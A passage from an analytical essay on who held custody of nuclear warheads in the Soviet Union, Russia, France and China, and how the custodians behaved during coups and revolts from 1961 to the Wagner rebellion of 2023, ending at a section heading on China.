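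The contrary view is that separation often has few drawbacks. Delay matters only if a state needs to fire quickly, and a government that has promised never to use nuclear weapons first (a no-first-use policy) has planned to wait. Narang argues that states prepared to absorb a nuclear strike before retaliating can keep tight control of their weapons, and China, which stores its warheads apart from its missiles, appears to be one. He adds that even Pakistan can keep its weapons apart in peacetime because the risk of an Indian attack without warning is "essentially zero". A small arsenal also needs fewer depots and guards and less transport, so a ruler can choose and watch the people involved more carefully.

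This view is persuasive for peacetime, when most coups would presumably happen. It is weaker for a small arsenal in a crisis, because an enemy might hope to destroy all of it at once, which is why Feaver treated small arsenals as a source of urgency. A no-first-use policy doesn't remove the problem, since enough warheads, guards and launchers must still survive the first strike and then come together.

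Separation also gets harder as weapons change. A depot guard can't withhold a missile submarine's warheads once it has sailed. India is building such submarines and adopting missiles stored in sealed canisters with the warheads already fitted. Indian officials told Arceneaux that codes and procedures would keep control in civilian hands. If they are right, these measures will take the place of a separate custodian.

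## What the KGB did and did not control

In the usual account, KGB troops controlled the stockpiles of Soviet nuclear warheads until the late 1960s, while the army had the missiles. According to Russian accounts, however, the atomic industry kept the warheads for roughly the first decade, and the defence ministry has kept them since 1958.

The KGB version reached English readers mainly through American works, whose evidence varied in quality. It appears in the US government's country studies, reference books on single countries that mostly compile published work and so add little independent support. Writers also trace it to a 1987 study of Soviet nuclear operations by the political scientist Stephen Meyer and to *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) by Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer. Meyer wrote while the Soviet government still treated warhead storage as a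 state secret, and outsiders had to reconstruct the system from Soviet military writing, defectors and released American intelligence. Blair published after the Soviet collapse, when Soviet officers had begun to talk, but his subject was the danger of accidental or unauthorised use in both superpowers' command systems, and who had guarded depots thirty years earlier was marginal to it.

American analysts still expected to find KGB troops near the weapons in the Soviet Union's last months. The Heritage Foundation's *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?* warned that republics trying to take strategic weapons might come into conflict with "the Soviet military and KGB troops". It could well have been right about which forces would fight, regardless of who controlled access to the depots.

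### Beria and the atomic industry

The story has some basis in the 1940s. In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938, in charge of a special committee to build the bomb. The police supplied prisoners for construction, spies to collect American and British secrets, and troops to seal off the laboratories. Under the committee, the First Main Directorate managed the laboratories and factories.

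The bomb project and the police were nevertheless separate organisations. Beria ran both for a few months in 1945, before the Soviet Union had any bombs, then gave up the police ministry around the start of 1946 and kept the bomb project. He ran both again from March 1953, when Stalin died, until his colleagues had army officers arrest him that June. Those months in 1953 are the closest the Soviet Union came to having its bombs and its secret police under one man. Soviet leaders set up the KGB only in March 1954, after they had moved the bomb project into a new civilian ministry with the deliberately dull name of Medium Machine Building. The police still protected the project's secrets but had lost Beria, the patron who had given them power over it.

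General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, a former head of the 12th Main Directorate, writes in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons") that the First Main Directorate formed its own units to accept warheads from the factories, store them and maintain them. Two successive departments of the industry ran these units from 1953 to 1958. Verkhovtsev calls the units military, although they belonged to the industry, so the term "civilian custody" fits the ministry at the top but poorly describes the depots.

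Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also writes that the industry stored the weapons, assembled them and delivered them to the troops during the first decade. He says this was for a practical reason, because the industry stored the first weapons as components that only specialised crews could assemble. The armed forces would receive weapons only when they needed them, and he infers that releasing them would have required a joint decision by the political and military leadership.

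Podvig's and Verkhovtsev's accounts are not fully independent, since Podvig cites the directorate's semi-official history. Still, a general writing about his own service has little reason to say that the industry had custody for the first ten years unless it is true.

### How the defence ministry got the warheads

The military developed its own nuclear organisation alongside the industry's. On 4 September 1947 the General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, created a special department for nuclear weapons, and the 12th Main Directorate still celebrates that date as its anniversary. In 1949 the department became the defence ministry's Sixth Directorate, which oversaw the military's part in developing and testing the weapons. In March 1957 the directorate took over the service that monitored nuclear explosions abroad, but none of these duties gave it custody of warheads.

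Verkhovtsev gives two dates for the handover of the warheads. He writes that by the beginning of 1958 the defence ministry had received the industry's storage department, the central depots with their warheads, and the training centres for assembly crews. Later in the same article he dates the transfer of the central depots to August 1958, without explaining the difference. Perhaps the department changed ministries first and the depots followed over several months. Podvig also gives 1958 as the year the 12th Main Directorate took over, so it is safest to say that the transfer was complete by that August.

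However, FAS says the directorate originated in 1949, when the First Main Directorate and the military's special department merged into one body that already managed the stockpile. If so, the defence ministry had the warheads nine years earlier than Verkhovtsev says. His account is more credible because he ran the organisation and can name the industry departments that held the depots in between.

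His account of the transfer does not mention the KGB. That is some evidence against the familiar claim, but an official history of a military service might omit the secret police out of pride or secrecy. The omission is compatible with KGB guards at the gate, but much harder to reconcile with KGB ownership of the depots, because then the industry would have had nothing to hand over.

After the transfer, the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. If ordered, the directorate would have brought the warheads from its stores, much as it does for the Iskander today. Podvig notes that naval weapons were different from the start, because from the late 1950s a ship's crew took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once they were on board.

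### What a CIA source reported in 1961

The best contemporary evidence for a large KGB role is in the CIA's *Soviet Nuclear Weapons*, which reports what a single source knew up to mid-1961. According to the source, the Chief Artillery Directorate, which supplied the army's guns and missiles, was responsible for storing and transporting warheads, and one of its generals was responsible for coordinating security at the storage sites with the KGB.

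The KGB did much more than coordinate, however. The source said that it guarded the depots and controlled their security. It also escorted warheads directly to the receiving units in specially equipped railway wagons. Warheads and missiles stayed in separate places until someone decided to use them. A depot could issue a warhead only on the authority of the Communist Party's Central Committee, passed through the defence minister to the missile commander. The general commanding a front, a wartime group of armies, would have no stock of his own.

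If the source was right, the KGB had much of the custody, because its men controlled the army's access to the warheads at the depot and on the railway. An artillery general's responsibility for storage would not have given him access if they refused it.

There are several reasons to doubt him. The CIA marked the information as unevaluated. The source mentioned an assembly point near Klintsy, in western Russia, but according to the report he could not say where the stores or plants were. More seriously, he named the artillery directorate as the custodian and did not mention the 12th Main Directorate, which had been in charge for about three years. The report carries the codeword CHICKADEE, which the CIA used for information from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain. Penkovsky had taken a missile course at the Dzerzhinsky Academy,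 which the report also mentions. If he was the source, he would have known much more about the missile troops than about the warhead depots.

He may also have been describing one part of the system accurately. Soviet field armies had small warhead stores for their short-range missiles, and artillery officers had some responsibility for them. Someone who learned about those stores could easily have mistaken them for the whole system. If so, the KGB escorts may also have been real, at least for some journeys in the early 1960s.

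### Four jobs near a warhead

The claim that the KGB "controlled" the stockpiles combines four jobs. Custodians physically hold the warheads. Perimeter guards keep outsiders away from the depot. Counter-intelligence officers watch the custodians for spies, plots and disloyalty. Communications troops run the lines on which leaders give orders.

| Job | Who did it until 1958 | Who did it afterwards | Evidence for a KGB role |
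|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The atomic industry's military units | The 12th Main Directorate and the armed services' own storage units | Weak, apart from the escorts in the CIA report |
| Guarding the perimeter | Probably security troops, at least in part | KGB guards in 1961, according to the CIA source; military guards at a large depot later | Fair for the early 1960s |
| Counter-intelligence | The secret police, and the KGB from 1954 | The KGB | Strong |
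| Secure communications | The secret police for government telephones | The KGB for government telephones; the military for nuclear orders | Strong for the leaders' telephones, weak for launch orders |

Saichuk's *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"* gives the clearest picture of the later Soviet depots, based on military district records and officers' recollections, mostly from Ukraine. The central storage sites answered only to the 12th Main Directorate. In 1964 the chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District reported that his headquarters did not correspond with the sites and did not have accurate information on their real names or locations. A district commander who wanted to seize warheads would therefore have had to locate the sites first.

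One of these sites, Makarov-1, covered 1,800 hectares behind a 17-kilometre fence. It had more than 100 officers and about 700 conscripts, and its own battalion to run the electrified barriers and stand guard. The KGB had a department in the closed town next to the depot, where 3,200 people lived. Saichuk does not date this description, but it probably reflects a later period than the CIA report, so the KGB may have provided the guards in 1961 and the army afterwards. It is fairly clear that in the later period soldiers held the warheads and guarded the fence, while the KGB had an office nearby.

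The depot staff could also refuse orders without help from the KGB. In peacetime a store could issue warheads to the troops only on a written order from the chief of the General Staff. At the end of 1975 General Viktor Kulikov, who held that post, visited a division of the Strategic Rocket Forces and told its missile base to deliver four warheads. He gave the order aloud, and the head of the base, a soldier rather than a KGB officer, refused it. The officer insisted on speaking to Kulikov alone because the subject was too secret for the others in the room, and Kulikov conceded that he was right. This is a retold anecdote about an inspection, not a crisis, so it is weak evidence of what the same officer would have done under armed threat.

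An incident in Belarus in 1976 suggests that a KGB officer's position was weaker. Lieutenant-General Armenopolov, commander of the 28th Army, came to inspect its warhead store. He brought people who had not been approved by the head of the army's special department, the KGB's counter-intelligence office within the army. Armenopolov found that most of the loading vehicles had flat tyres, declared an alert and ordered the base to deliver six warheads to the missile brigade within four hours. The special department's head objected that this was an abuse of authority and threatened to report it. Armenopolov then posted his signals chief at the communications console to stop anyone from contacting the district or Moscow until the test was over. Fourteen hours later, no vehicle had left the park.

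The KGB officer could not close the store or countermand the order. He could only report to his superiors, and a general who controlled the telephones prevented him from doing so for most of a day. A real plotter would have done the same. Counter-intelligence helps against a conspiracy that takes weeks to organise, because informers have time to hear about it, but it protects much less once the commander has started to act.

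The KGB's control of communications gave it power mainly over the leaders. It ran the government's secure telephone network, and in August 1991 it cut off President Gorbachev's lines at his Crimean holiday house, although it had no warheads. The officers who kept his nuclear communications equipment there took orders only from him and had to coordinate with the KGB only on their movements around the estate. Orders to the weapons went through separate channels. According to Podvig, the armed forces at first relied on their ordinary chain of command and their own cable and radio links, and units checked each order against codes that the General Staff had sent out beforehand.

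### Warheads in Cuba, 1962

The Soviet deployment to Cuba tested these arrangements outside the Soviet Union. Moscow shipped medium-range missiles to the island in the summer and autumn of 1962, and the first warheads arrived early in October. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of storing the warheads, writes in his memoir that his nuclear unit worked separately from the missile troops. Missile officers would have needed a launch order from the General Staff through their own chain of command. Beloborodov's officers would have needed separate codes before issuing any warheads, and he says those codes never came.

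General Issa Pliev, who commanded all the Soviet forces in Cuba, could not order the use of nuclear weapons or even have the warheads released from storage. On 8 September the defence ministry drafted an order that would have allowed him to use short-range nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow and had no other adequate means of defence. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, did not sign it.

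Beloborodov wrote long afterwards and had reason to present his unit as careful. But his account of two chains of command fits Pliev's lack of authority, and the custodians he describes were defence ministry officers. Both chains ended at that ministry in Moscow, so the arrangement restrained Pliev but not Malinovsky, the defence minister.

The Soviet deployment to Cuba also counts against the idea that separate custody was mainly a defence against coups. Nobody could have used a warhead there to seize power in Moscow. The danger was that an officer under American attack would fire without permission, and Moscow kept warheads away from missile crews there much as it did at home. It did not do the same at sea, where each of the four submarines it sent towards Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo in its crew's custody.

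### Who had custody, and was a coup the reason?

The evidence indicates that industry had custody of the warheads until 1958 and that the military had it afterwards, under KGB watch. The claim that the KGB had full custody rests mostly on Western works written without access to Soviet records, and on one CIA source who named the wrong custodian. It is plausible that KGB troops guarded some depots and escorted some shipments into the early 1960s. That would have mattered in a coup, because guards can refuse to open a gate. But another organisation would still have run the depots, and there is no good evidence that the KGB could issue a warhead or decide who received one.

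Better evidence may exist in Kyiv. Jones reports in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?* that the archive of the Ukrainian KGB is open and holds many Soviet nuclear secrets. Saichuk counts 38 nuclear storage and support facilities on Ukrainian territory, so the files might include instructions on what KGB officers could and could not do at a depot. Such an order from around 1960 would be stronger evidence than the memoirs.

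None of these accounts cites a Soviet document that gives fear of a coup as the motive for any of the arrangements. Verkhovtsev writes that strict measures limited access to the weapons and ruled out their unauthorised use from the first days. He lists the principles as dividing functions within the military, admitting few people, checking everything and keeping it secret. These rules would hinder a thief, a spy or a careless technician as much as a plotter. Podvig explains the early centralisation by the complexity of the weapons. He reports that the command system Soviet engineers began to design in the late 1960s was meant to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

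Blair goes further in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for an American commission on missile threats. He credits the Soviet designers with extraordinary efforts to keep control central, and with safety features that often exceeded American standards. Yet he writes that they "failed to anticipate, understandably," dangers that arose after the Soviet collapse, and he names coups first. Blair knew this system as well as any Western writer, so his judgement is a serious problem for anyone who presents the Soviet system as a model of coup-proofing.

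The timing also fits badly with the idea that custody protected against coups. In June 1953 the leadership's most urgent fear was of Beria, the police chief, and it relied on the army to remove him. His successors had little reason to want the secret police to hold the bombs. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, dismissed Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, whom the party accused of building up his own power in the army. If Khrushchev had been using custody as protection against his generals, he should have tightened it then, but the defence ministry received the warheads within the year.

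Supporters of the coup motive could reply that Khrushchev may have felt safe enough to hand over the warheads precisely because Zhukov had gone. They could add that leaders rarely write down that they distrust their own army, so the lack of a document is weak evidence against the motive. Both points are fair, but the first makes the theory hard to refute, since either tighter or looser custody after Zhukov's fall would then confirm it. The party did worry about ambitious marshals, and it seems to have dealt with this by controlling appointments, placing political officers and KGB informers in the ranks, and, if the CIA source was right on this point, reserving the release of warheads to the Central Committee.

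### Why separation weakened, and what the FSB does now

The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles were few and could not stay at high readiness, so keeping their warheads in separate custody added little to the launch delay. Podvig writes that planners in the 1960s counted on having time in a crisis to bring the forces up to readiness. Missiles in underground silos, which arrived in the second half of the decade, could stand ready continuously. Storing their warheads in depots would have removed that advantage, so the directorate adopted its present practice of handing armed missiles over to their crews.

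Moscow kept warheads on its missiles even though it did not plan to fire first or on the first warning. A government commission of the late 1960s recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating from hardened silos. That strategy also required warheads on the missiles, because a silo could survive a strike that destroyed the warhead depot or the road between them. The growing number of warheads added to the pressure to keep them on missiles. The 43rd Rocket Army, based mainly in Ukraine and Belarus, had about 200 warheads in 1962 and 1,875 in 1985, according to Saichuk.

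Short-range forces kept the older system, and exercises exposed its problems. In a February 1979 exercise, a missile brigade and the convoy bringing its warheads could not find each other, because secrecy rules required an inconspicuous meeting point and the convoy had too few radios. They also missed the signal to begin the transfer. Planners later chose more conspicuous meeting points, such as crossroads. In other exercises, Bulgarian troops practised for years with a helicopter that could not lift a real warhead. They learned this almost by accident, because the Soviets had kept the warhead's weight secret from them.

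The change to armed silo missiles may also explain the date in the familiar claim, which matches nothing in the KGB's own history. Separate custody of warheads for the main long-range missiles ended in the late 1960s, when the 12th Main Directorate gave them up. An outside observer who believed the KGB was the custodian, and who learned that missile crews received their warheads around then, would naturally conclude that the KGB had held them until that point, though this explanation is conjecture. From then on, the leadership had to rely mainly on launch codes and procedures to restrain the crews of those missiles, who already had the weapons.

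The Federal Security Service, or FSB, is the KGB's main domestic successor and inherited its counter-intelligence work in the armed forces. Verkhovtsev writes that security bodies vet everyone who gets access to warheads, and that the directorate also gives all its warhead handlers polygraph tests. He does not name the bodies, but the FSB probably does much of the vetting. The Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, now also runs secure government communications. There is no good public evidence that either agency stores Russia's warheads or can issue them. An FSB officer who suspects a depot commander can report him and perhaps end his career, but the commander has the warheads until someone replaces him.

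## What happened to warheads during coups and revolts

Only a crisis shows whether a depot's keepers will follow its rules, and there have been few. Sokolski and Tertrais count nine states that have built nuclear weapons, excluding Israel. Political crises affected the security or control of the weapons in four of them: France, China, Pakistan, and the Soviet Union with its successor Russia. Pakistan's army already had the arsenal when it took power in 1999, so it did not need to seize warheads. The other three had five crises between them. No secret police force held the warheads in any of the five, so these cases test whether it helps to keep warheads away from the delivery force, and only indirectly whether secret police would do that well.

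### A test device in the Sahara, 1961

Four French generals who wanted to stop Algeria from becoming independent seized Algiers during the night of 21–22 April 1961. They soon had the support of about 25,000 troops. About 1,000 miles to the south, at Reggan in the Sahara, French scientists and soldiers were preparing to test France's fourth nuclear device. The head of the test group, air force general Jean Thiry, reported to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris. The command in Algiers supplied his base but did not give him orders.

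Bruno Tertrais reconstructed the episode from memoirs and interviews for his chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais. He thinks it is only partly true that France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels, as writers on nuclear terrorism have often claimed. General Maurice Challe, the leader of the revolt, telephoned Thiry, whom he knew well, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. President Charles de Gaulle had meanwhile ordered the test brought forward from 1 May. Three men who worked for him later said he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. If he had feared capture, he could have had the device destroyed immediately.

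Thiry gave Challe vague answers and hesitated for at least a day, and an unfavourable wind forecast gave him a reason to wait. On 23 April the base learned that the commander of French forces in the Sahara had joined the rebels, and his headquarters told units in the region to obey Challe. Another 424 soldiers were at the site with tanks for an exercise, and some of the troops there openly sympathised with the revolt. The colonel in charge of the test centre kept the armoured units out in the desert by pretending this was part of the exercise. The civilian engineers urged Thiry to go ahead. By one account they sent out an empty convoy under heavy guard and drove the nuclear part of the device to the test tower in a small Citroën.

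The device went off at 6:05 on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up. It yielded around one kiloton, though its designers had expected at least six. The weather had turned bad overnight, and the engineer Pierre Billaud thought Thiry should normally have postponed the test.

The rebels do not seem to have made the bomb a priority. Two of the four generals had opposed the French nuclear programme. When Billaud, who was in charge of the device, had to land in Algiers on his way to Reggan, a rebel unit checked his papers and let him continue. The rebels could not have used the device as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower, some 50 kilometres from the stores. Tertrais thinks they could have used it for blackmail or, more likely, as a symbol.

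The separate chain of command helped because Challe could not order Thiry to keep the bomb and had to ask him. But Thiry was a general with friends among the rebels, and he was slow to decide whom to obey. If the coup had lasted another week, the bomb's security would have depended largely on which side he thought was winning.

### Factions in China's nuclear programme, 1966–67

During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong encouraged young radicals called Red Guards to attack officials he considered disloyal. China had only just begun to make warheads. In another chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, Mark Stokes writes that a unit called 22 Base kept them in Qinghai province, near the factory that made them. The base belonged to a military research commission, and the missile force had no control over the warheads in peacetime.

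In September 1966 the engineers at the factory split into rival factions. The following month the missile force launched a missile with a live 12-kiloton warhead across populated parts of western China. The test was probably authorised, although Stokes writes that some thought it was not. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the nuclear programme, later called it "a somewhat risky assignment", which suggests that he knew about it beforehand. The missile force also needed someone else to release the warhead. Separate custody did not prevent this reckless test, presumably because the custodians or their superiors had agreed to it.

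In January 1967 radicals from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew, tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had them intercepted. Wang Enmao, who ran both the party and the army in Xinjiang, threatened to take over the Lop Nur test base unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Stokes dates the threat to February 1967, whereas Tertrais puts it around December 1966 and describes it as indirect. Wang was trying to protect his position in Xinjiang, not to stage a coup. The warhead store was in the next province, so seizing Lop Nur would have stopped the testing programme and given him, at most, any device awaiting a test there.

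The worst violence happened in Qinghai, where the warheads were. Radicals from the factory helped Red Guards occupy the provincial newspaper's building. On 23 February 1967 soldiers retook it and killed 169 civilians. In March Premier Zhou Enlai authorised martial law in the province, and the army took control of the factory. He gave the task to a committee under Jia Qianrui, the general who had chosen sites for storing warheads. The programme tested its first hydrogen bomb that June.

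Stokes's evidence is limited, and no source shows that any faction got near a warhead. Keeping warheads away from the missile force helped little here, because the danger came from the people who made the warheads and from nearby officials. Leaders in Beijing regained control of the factory by sending troops.

### Evacuating Baku, January 1990

The Soviet Union still had nuclear weapons in many of its outlying republics in 1990. In Azerbaijan, soldiers from the 12th Main Directorate had custody of them. The Popular Front, a loose opposition movement, included many people who wanted independence. According to the journalists Leslie and Andrew Cockburn, one radical, Nimet Panakhov, promised a crowd in January 1990 that he would take control of the Soviet nuclear weapons.

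Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, collected reports of three incidents, two of which may describe the same attack. In one, a Russian journalist wrote that nationalists attacked an air-defence unit that looked after warheads near Baku and captured its commander, but the unit held out because it had been ordered to dig trenches beforehand. In the other, the Cockburns describe 24 hours of fighting at a naval base that stored nuclear torpedoes. Sokov is not sure that there were any nuclear torpedoes on the Caspian Sea, because the Soviet navy had no major enemy there.

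The third report comes from a participant interviewed anonymously in 1991, and a second source confirmed its outline. At least three Tu-22M3 bombers were preparing to fly warheads out of an airfield near Baku when a crowd, mostly women, children and old men, occupied the runway. The airmen then heard that trucks or buses full of armed men were on their way. The captain of the first bomber had its cannon fired into the concrete, starting close to the plane and moving towards the crowd, until the people ran. The bombers then took off one after another.

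If these reports are right, the armed forces supplied the trenches, warning and aircraft that the custodians needed. A custodian on bad terms with the army might have been besieged in the depot, unable to move the weapons. The attackers came from outside the state, so a rivalry between custodian and army would only have helped them. Moscow responded by withdrawing warheads from nearly all the outlying republics over the next year or so. By the spring of 1991, short-range weapons probably remained only in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

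### How three men cut off Gorbachev, August 1991

The Moscow coup of August 1991 was the only one of these crises in which the plotters already ran the ministry that held the warheads. They included the Soviet vice-president, the prime minister, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. They wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would have given more power to the republics. They had no particular use for nuclear weapons, but they had to isolate Gorbachev, which also cut him off from the system for ordering a nuclear strike.

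He had access to that system through the Cheget, a console in a briefcase that the Soviet Union introduced in 1983. There were three: one for the country's leader, one for the defence minister and one for the chief of the general staff, who in 1991 was General Mikhail Moiseyev. Sokov explains that the leader's console had priority. It let him raise the alert level and, once the early-warning system had registered an attack, authorise a launch. The other two consoles mainly let their holders confer with him and advise him. Those holders could authorise a launch only if a preliminary order had already gone out and the leader's console had been out of contact for a long time.

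At 16:32 on 18 August the lines to Gorbachev's holiday house at Foros, in Crimea, went dead. The officers on duty with his console were in a guesthouse about 100 metres away. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what they told Russian prosecutors. General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the Soviet ground forces and one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the communications were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. When the relief crew arrived the next morning, a KGB border guard turned them away. They had spent the night at a military resort without television or radio and knew nothing of the coup until the guard gave them a transistor radio. In Moscow, a duty officer told the colonel responsible for the president's nuclear link that a rock slide had damaged the cable.

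That afternoon the crew flew from Foros to Moscow with the console, whose memory they had erased. Gorbachev regained control only after the coup had failed, by Sokov's count about 73 hours after losing it. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* puts the reconnection a little later, in the early hours of 22 August.

Sokov concludes that removing the president from control took only three men. Kryuchkov's KGB provided the president's bodyguards and ran his telephones, and Yazov and Moiseyev ran the nuclear command system, so they didn't have to touch a warhead. Tsypkin blames politics more than technology, because the officers who looked after the console accepted the KGB's interference out of a decades-old fear of the agency.

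### Bombs on the aircraft

On the morning of 19 August the plotters put the nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours, apparently to warn the United States and NATO not to interfere. Sokov believes they did this by a direct order that bypassed the commanders of the air force, navy and rocket forces. A former submarine commander later said that all the Northern Fleet's strategic submarines went on alert, including those in port, which could fire from the surface.

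According to a man who was then a navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Far East, staff of the 12th Main Directorate loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's Su-24M aircraft, which he could not remember them doing before. He said the crews received one envelope with codes for arming the weapons and another with their target, and had to be ready to take off within an hour. An hour later, their commanders extended the limit to four hours. Sokov took the account from a 2011 blog entry, so it is weak evidence, though the procedure it describes is plausible.

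If this account is true, separate custody helped the leaders of the August 1991 coup. General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, openly refused to support them. But the custodians answered to Yazov, so they could put nuclear weapons on Shaposhnikov's aircraft without his consent. Had the air force held its own bombs, his refusal might have kept them in storage. Separate custody is meant to guard against disloyal officers in the delivery force, but in this case the disloyal officers controlled the custodians.

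The crews of the long-range missiles already had the warheads, so there was no separate custodian who could refuse to release them. Much therefore depended on General Yuri Maksimov, the commander of the rocket forces, who lowered the alert level of mobile missiles. Some writers say he did this to reassure Washington. Another view is that he wanted the missiles back in their garrisons, where the crews' superiors could watch them directly.

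### Could the plotters have launched?

The day after the coup collapsed, the Los Angeles Times quoted experts who were worried about the launch codes (*Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls*, 1991). The plotters were believed to have had all of them. The codes alone were probably not enough for a launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a detailed account of Soviet and Russian procedures, the system could transmit a launch order only after receiving a signal that an enemy missile attack was under way. Officers at the General Staff's command post could generate that signal by hand, but only on an order from both the supreme commander and the defence minister. Only the supreme commander could give the preliminary command that connected the system for launch.

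The plotters included the defence minister, Yazov, but it is much less clear whether they had a supreme commander. On paper, Vice-President Gennady Yanaev could succeed Gorbachev, but Tsypkin found no evidence that Yanaev ever received a console. To fake an attack warning, the plotters would also have needed help from the duty officers at the command post. Sokov thinks that Yazov and Moiseyev could have ordered retaliation if the early-warning system had registered an attack, but he leaves open whether they could have launched without one.

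Tsypkin gives a more reassuring account. He reports that operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining consoles once Gorbachev's had disappeared, and that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block any orders from the plotters to the strategic forces. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three consoles useless by changing the codes. Sokov does not believe him, partly because the alert probably went out through the same system. Moiseyev had also supported the coup and had good reason to claim afterwards that he had kept the weapons safe.

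Insiders disagreed about whether the strategic forces could be used without the president. The colonel in charge of the president's link testified that nobody could command them without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. The colonel may have meant the normal system and Maslyukov a reserve one. Most likely, the plotters could have answered a real attack but could not have started a war without persuading many more people to help them. The greater danger was probably that the Americans would misread the alert.

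Nuclear weapons did not decide the outcome of the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that key army units disobeyed orders and sided with the plotters' opponents. The loyalty of troops in the city mattered more than control of the nuclear briefcase, as research on coups would predict. When the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev on 2 September about control of the weapons during his detention, Nunn "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021). American intelligence analysts, however, judged that month that protection of the warheads was generally adequate unless there was a crisis as serious as civil war, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

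### Taking the guards and telephones away from the KGB

In September 1991, in response to the coup, the government moved the protection of top leaders from the KGB to a separate service that reported directly to the president. On 24 December Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, put government communications under a new agency, known by its Russian initials as FAPSI, which reported to him. As a result, no single official could order the bodyguards to hold the president and the telephone engineers to cut him off. Yeltsin created a third body to run the leadership's wartime bunkers.

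Russia's prime minister is next in line to the president but has no nuclear console, so if someone isolates the president, the military has full control. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian specialist in nuclear policy, proposed giving the prime minister the console held by the chief of the general staff, but nobody acted on the proposal.

A separate guard service could also abuse its position. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his own security chief, General Alexander Korzhakov, took the Cheget, the president's nuclear briefcase. Korzhakov reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power."

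Vladimir Putin later reversed part of the separation. In 2003 he divided FAPSI, returned its electronic eavesdropping to the FSB, and placed government communications in the Federal Protective Service, alongside his bodyguards. Tsypkin thinks this would make it hard to cut off Putin's communications, because the service answers only to him. The arrangement protects him from the FSB, but it also puts his guards and telephones back under one chief, as they were under Kryuchkov, who helped lead the 1991 coup against Gorbachev.

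### Wagner and Voronezh-45, June 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the owner of the private army Wagner, rebelled on 23 June 2023 and sent his men towards Moscow. He wanted to remove the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, whom he blamed for failures in Ukraine. The regular army did almost nothing to stop him, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). His men took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, the main command centre for the war, and effectively held two senior generals hostage.

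During the Wagner rebellion, about 75 vehicles left the main column and turned east. The Moscow Times' *Wagner Neared Russian Nuclear Base During Rebellion* (2023) reports that they got to within about 110 kilometres of Voronezh-45, a nuclear weapons store that the 12th Main Directorate runs and guards. Reuters had tracked the group through videos and interviews with residents, some of whom heard gunfire and explosions along the route. In *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt*, the agency wrote that it lost track of the fighters once they reached more rural areas and could not confirm what happened next.

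What happened next is in dispute. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that the fighters reached the base and wanted small Soviet-era nuclear devices to strengthen their position. The Kyiv Post quotes him as saying that "the doors of the storage were closed" and that the fighters did not get into the technical section. The newspaper also cites an unnamed Kremlin insider with military connections who confirmed parts of his account. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the Kremlin had no such information and that the claim looked like "a new piece of fake news", according to TASS's *Kremlin rejects Kiev's claim Wagner fighters reached nuclear base during mutiny*. Western officials repeatedly said that the stockpile was never in danger. The Independent's *How a nuclear superpower was brought to the edge of civil war* reports that American and British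 officials saw no significant change in Russia's nuclear posture.

Ukraine was at war with Russia and gained from making Russia's arsenal look insecure, and the Kremlin had as much reason to deny Budanov's story. The detail about backpack-sized devices is the weakest part of it. In 2001 the head of the 12th Main Directorate said that Russia had eliminated all its portable nuclear devices, and Sokov finds this credible because such weapons do not last long without refurbishment. The nuclear historian Mariana Budjeryn pointed out in an article on Middle East Transparent that outsiders do not know whether the store held any warheads at the time. The confirmed facts are that an armed column turned towards the area and that the rebellion ended the same weekend.

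In both versions, the doors stayed shut. If Budanov is right, the custodians did what a ruler would want, although for a few hours at most, and the army outside showed little sign of coming to help. A longer revolt would have been a harder test, and Prigozhin might not have needed to break in. One of his two hostages in Rostov was a deputy minister of defence, and the defence ministry runs the depot. A release order would probably have had to come from someone more senior, but Prigozhin wanted to remove two such men. The defence minister commands the custodians, and in Soviet times a written order from the chief of the general staff opened the stores.

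## China: warheads stored apart from missiles under the party's military commission

China's warhead guards and missile crews, like Russia's, answer to the same superior, but in China it is the party's Central Military Commission instead of a defence ministry. Mark Stokes points out in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais that the commission gets its power from the Communist Party's Central Committee, not from state law. Because soldiers run the depots, the party's protection against a coup depends on its control of the army.

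### How the party commands the missile force

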